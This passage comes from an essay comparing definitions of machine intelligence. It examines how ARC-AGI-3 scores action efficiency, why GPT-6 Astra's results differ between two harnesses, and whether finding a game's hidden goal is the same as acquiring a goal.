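| C | 910 | 90 | 0.4 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0004 |

A and B end up with equal skill, but A is ten times as intelligent because it needed far less experience. C practised as little as A, but its programmers had already given it most of what it needed.

Legg and Hutter's formula also gives A a higher score than B if it counts the games they lost while learning. The two definitions differ more over C. Built-in knowledge that helps an agent collect rewards raises its universal intelligence but counts against the agent in Chollet's formula. Someone who wants to buy a machine that plays the game has no reason to care about the difference, but a researcher looking for a good learning method does, because A's method will probably be more useful for the next game.

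Because Goertzel's formula divides by the resources used, it gives a high score to a nearly useless program that uses almost none. Chollet avoids this problem by comparing what systems need to reach a set level of skill. But somebody still has to choose the level, the range of tasks and the weight of each task, so the result depends on those choices, as Goertzel's does.

The formula is also impossible to apply directly to a large language model, because nobody can work out how much of what the model learned in training is relevant to a given task. Chollet's practical solution was ARC-AGI-1, a test that accompanied his paper and requires only very basic prior knowledge, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

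Keeping experience out proved harder. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it checked a version of Google's Gemini 3 on the second edition. The puzzles represent colours by numbers, and the model correctly referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, although its instructions neither gave the code nor mentioned ARC. It had evidently seen such puzzles before. The Foundation believes that developers have trained their models, accidentally or deliberately, on so much ARC-like material that the models no longer need to adapt as much during the test.

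### ARC-AGI-3

The third edition, released in March 2026, consists of small games instead of puzzles. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a lesson, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and conventions such as green meaning "go".

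The scoring puts part of Chollet's definition into practice. For each level that a machine completes,

score = (actions a person needed ÷ actions the machine needed)²

up to a limit slightly above the human standard, which is roughly the middle performer among the people who finished that level. If the person needed 10 actions and the machine needed 20, the score is 25%. If the machine needed 100, it is 1%. Later levels count for more.

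This measures only the experience a system uses during the game. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, it doesn't count computation between moves. It also doesn't count years of earlier training. The designers rely on the novelty of the games to make previous knowledge useless.

The Foundation claims that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each one, and the Foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed it, so an ordinary person wouldn't necessarily complete them all.

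At the launch, the best score on the official leaderboard was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Much simpler programs had done better on an easier preview in 2025. One, which won a competition, learned to predict which actions would change the picture and scored 12.58%. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes another program, which doesn't learn. It keeps a map of the situations it has reached and explores them systematically, and it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels. By both Wang's and Chollet's definitions, a program that can't learn has no intelligence. This is presumably why the Foundation squares the ratio, so that inefficient exploration scores very little.

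### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations.

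| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning helps a great deal with the Standard harness but makes almost no difference with the other, probably because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to redo much of it. OpenAI had found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6, whose score tripled when its reasoning was kept and the conversation was condensed, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

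Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* stresses that rival developers can't use the adapter, so 62.7% is the fairer score for comparing companies. But a system can hardly learn without memory, and we wouldn't test a person by making her forget her reasoning after every move. For judging what the whole system can do, 99.9% is more informative. Which score measures how well Astra learns depends on whether the memory belongs to the agent, much as whether Agent57 chose its own goals depended on where we drew its boundary.

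Either score is far above the 0.50% of less than six months earlier. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of them. In 2019 Wang doubted that deep learning, the method behind such models, suited situations where information arrives piece by piece. Astra's results count against that doubt, at least for short games.

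The action counts don't show how intelligent Astra is by Chollet's formula. The formula has prior knowledge in its denominator, and Astra's training may have included any number of similar games. The private games are new, so Astra can't have memorised them, but practice at working out other strange games would still help. A better score could come from a better way of learning or from more practice beforehand, and the action counts don't show which. Live Science adds that the organisers don't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, since the games are closed and predictable in a way that the world isn't.

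### Is finding a hidden goal the same as acquiring one?

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report written before the launch, listed "goal acquisition" among the abilities the games would require. The launch paper calls this goal-setting and describes an agent that chooses its goals based on its "own intrinsic drive" and hints in its surroundings. If the games tested this ability, they would answer much of Weinbaum and Veitas's objection.

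The test is more modest. The official prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The designers decided what counts as winning, and the game moves on once the player achieves it. The model therefore has to discover each game's goal, but it has been told to pursue whatever goal it finds. ARC Prize's September description of goal-setting no longer mentions drive, only identifying what to aim for when rewards are rare.

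A woman joins a card game at a party where everyone is too busy to explain the rules. After a few rounds she realises that the aim is to get rid of all her cards. She has learned the goal of the game, but she already wanted to win when she sat down. If she came to prefer collecting the red cards because they were pretty, she would have acquired a new goal, which would make her lose the game.

Something similar happened when the Foundation tested people. It paid them a fixed fee plus $5 for every game they solved. A few rushed through the games, often giving up on hard ones to try more of the easy ones. The Foundation concluded that these players had misunderstood the incentives, and excluded their sessions. But they may instead have understood that easy games paid as much as hard ones. Either way, the results left out players who had a different goal.

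ARC-AGI-3 is therefore closer to Legg and Hutter's definition than its discussion of drives suggests. Their agent also has one fixed aim, to collect reward, and has to discover what brings reward in each environment. Russell's assistant similarly has to discover what a person wants. Finding a hidden goal is a valuable skill, since people rarely spell out everything they want. Goal-based definitions can already account for this skill, because an agent that misunderstands the goal will fail.

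A score for success doesn't isolate the skill of working out the aim. A player may complete a level by luck and realise only afterwards what the aim was, or see the aim at once but be unable to reach it. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) describes a collection of recordings of people thinking aloud as they play. Such recordings could show when a player first guesses the aim, which a list of moves can't.

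### Could success and learning be two concepts?

Wang and Chollet both object that an outcome doesn't show how a system acquired the ability to produce it. In *On the universal definition of intelligence* (January 2026), Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo compares definitions based on outcomes with definitions based on learning. He uses Carnap's criteria to assess six candidates, including problem-solving, maximising reward, adaptation and efficient learning.

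Chen usefully adds to the criterion of exactness that a word can be precise for both people and machines but mean different things for each. His example is "memory", since we can add more memory to a computer but not to a person. Astra's two scores illustrate the problem, because the harnesses differ in what they let the model remember, and no human player faces that choice. "Experience" in Chollet's formula may have the same problem. A child's years of looking at the world and a model's training on text are both experience, but there is no obvious way to measure them in the same units.

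Chen prefers to define intelligence by prediction. He finds that this definition explains a lot and is practical to test, but doesn't explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit the predictor. Someone who predicted every shower but never took an umbrella would not seem very intelligent. He therefore combines two abilities, predicting the future accurately and benefiting from the predictions. Requiring a benefit makes success part of the definition again and raises the question of goals, because whether rain is a benefit depends on whether one wants to water a field or dry the washing.

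Chen also recounts how Carnap dealt with "probability". Carnap noticed that scholars who were attacking one another's definitions were trying to define different things. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and others meant how often something happens in the long run. He concluded that no broader concept covers both, and gave each its own name.

Chen wants a single concept of intelligence, so that "more intelligent" means the same thing for people and machines. Carnap's solution may suit the dispute better, because how much a system can achieve and how efficiently it learns are different quantities. Systems A and B, for example, reached the same skill with very different amounts of practice. A person who is good at one is usually good at the other, which may be why one word has been enough to describe people. Developers can give a machine great skill without making it an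 efficient learner, so a researcher studying machines needs to say which she is measuring.
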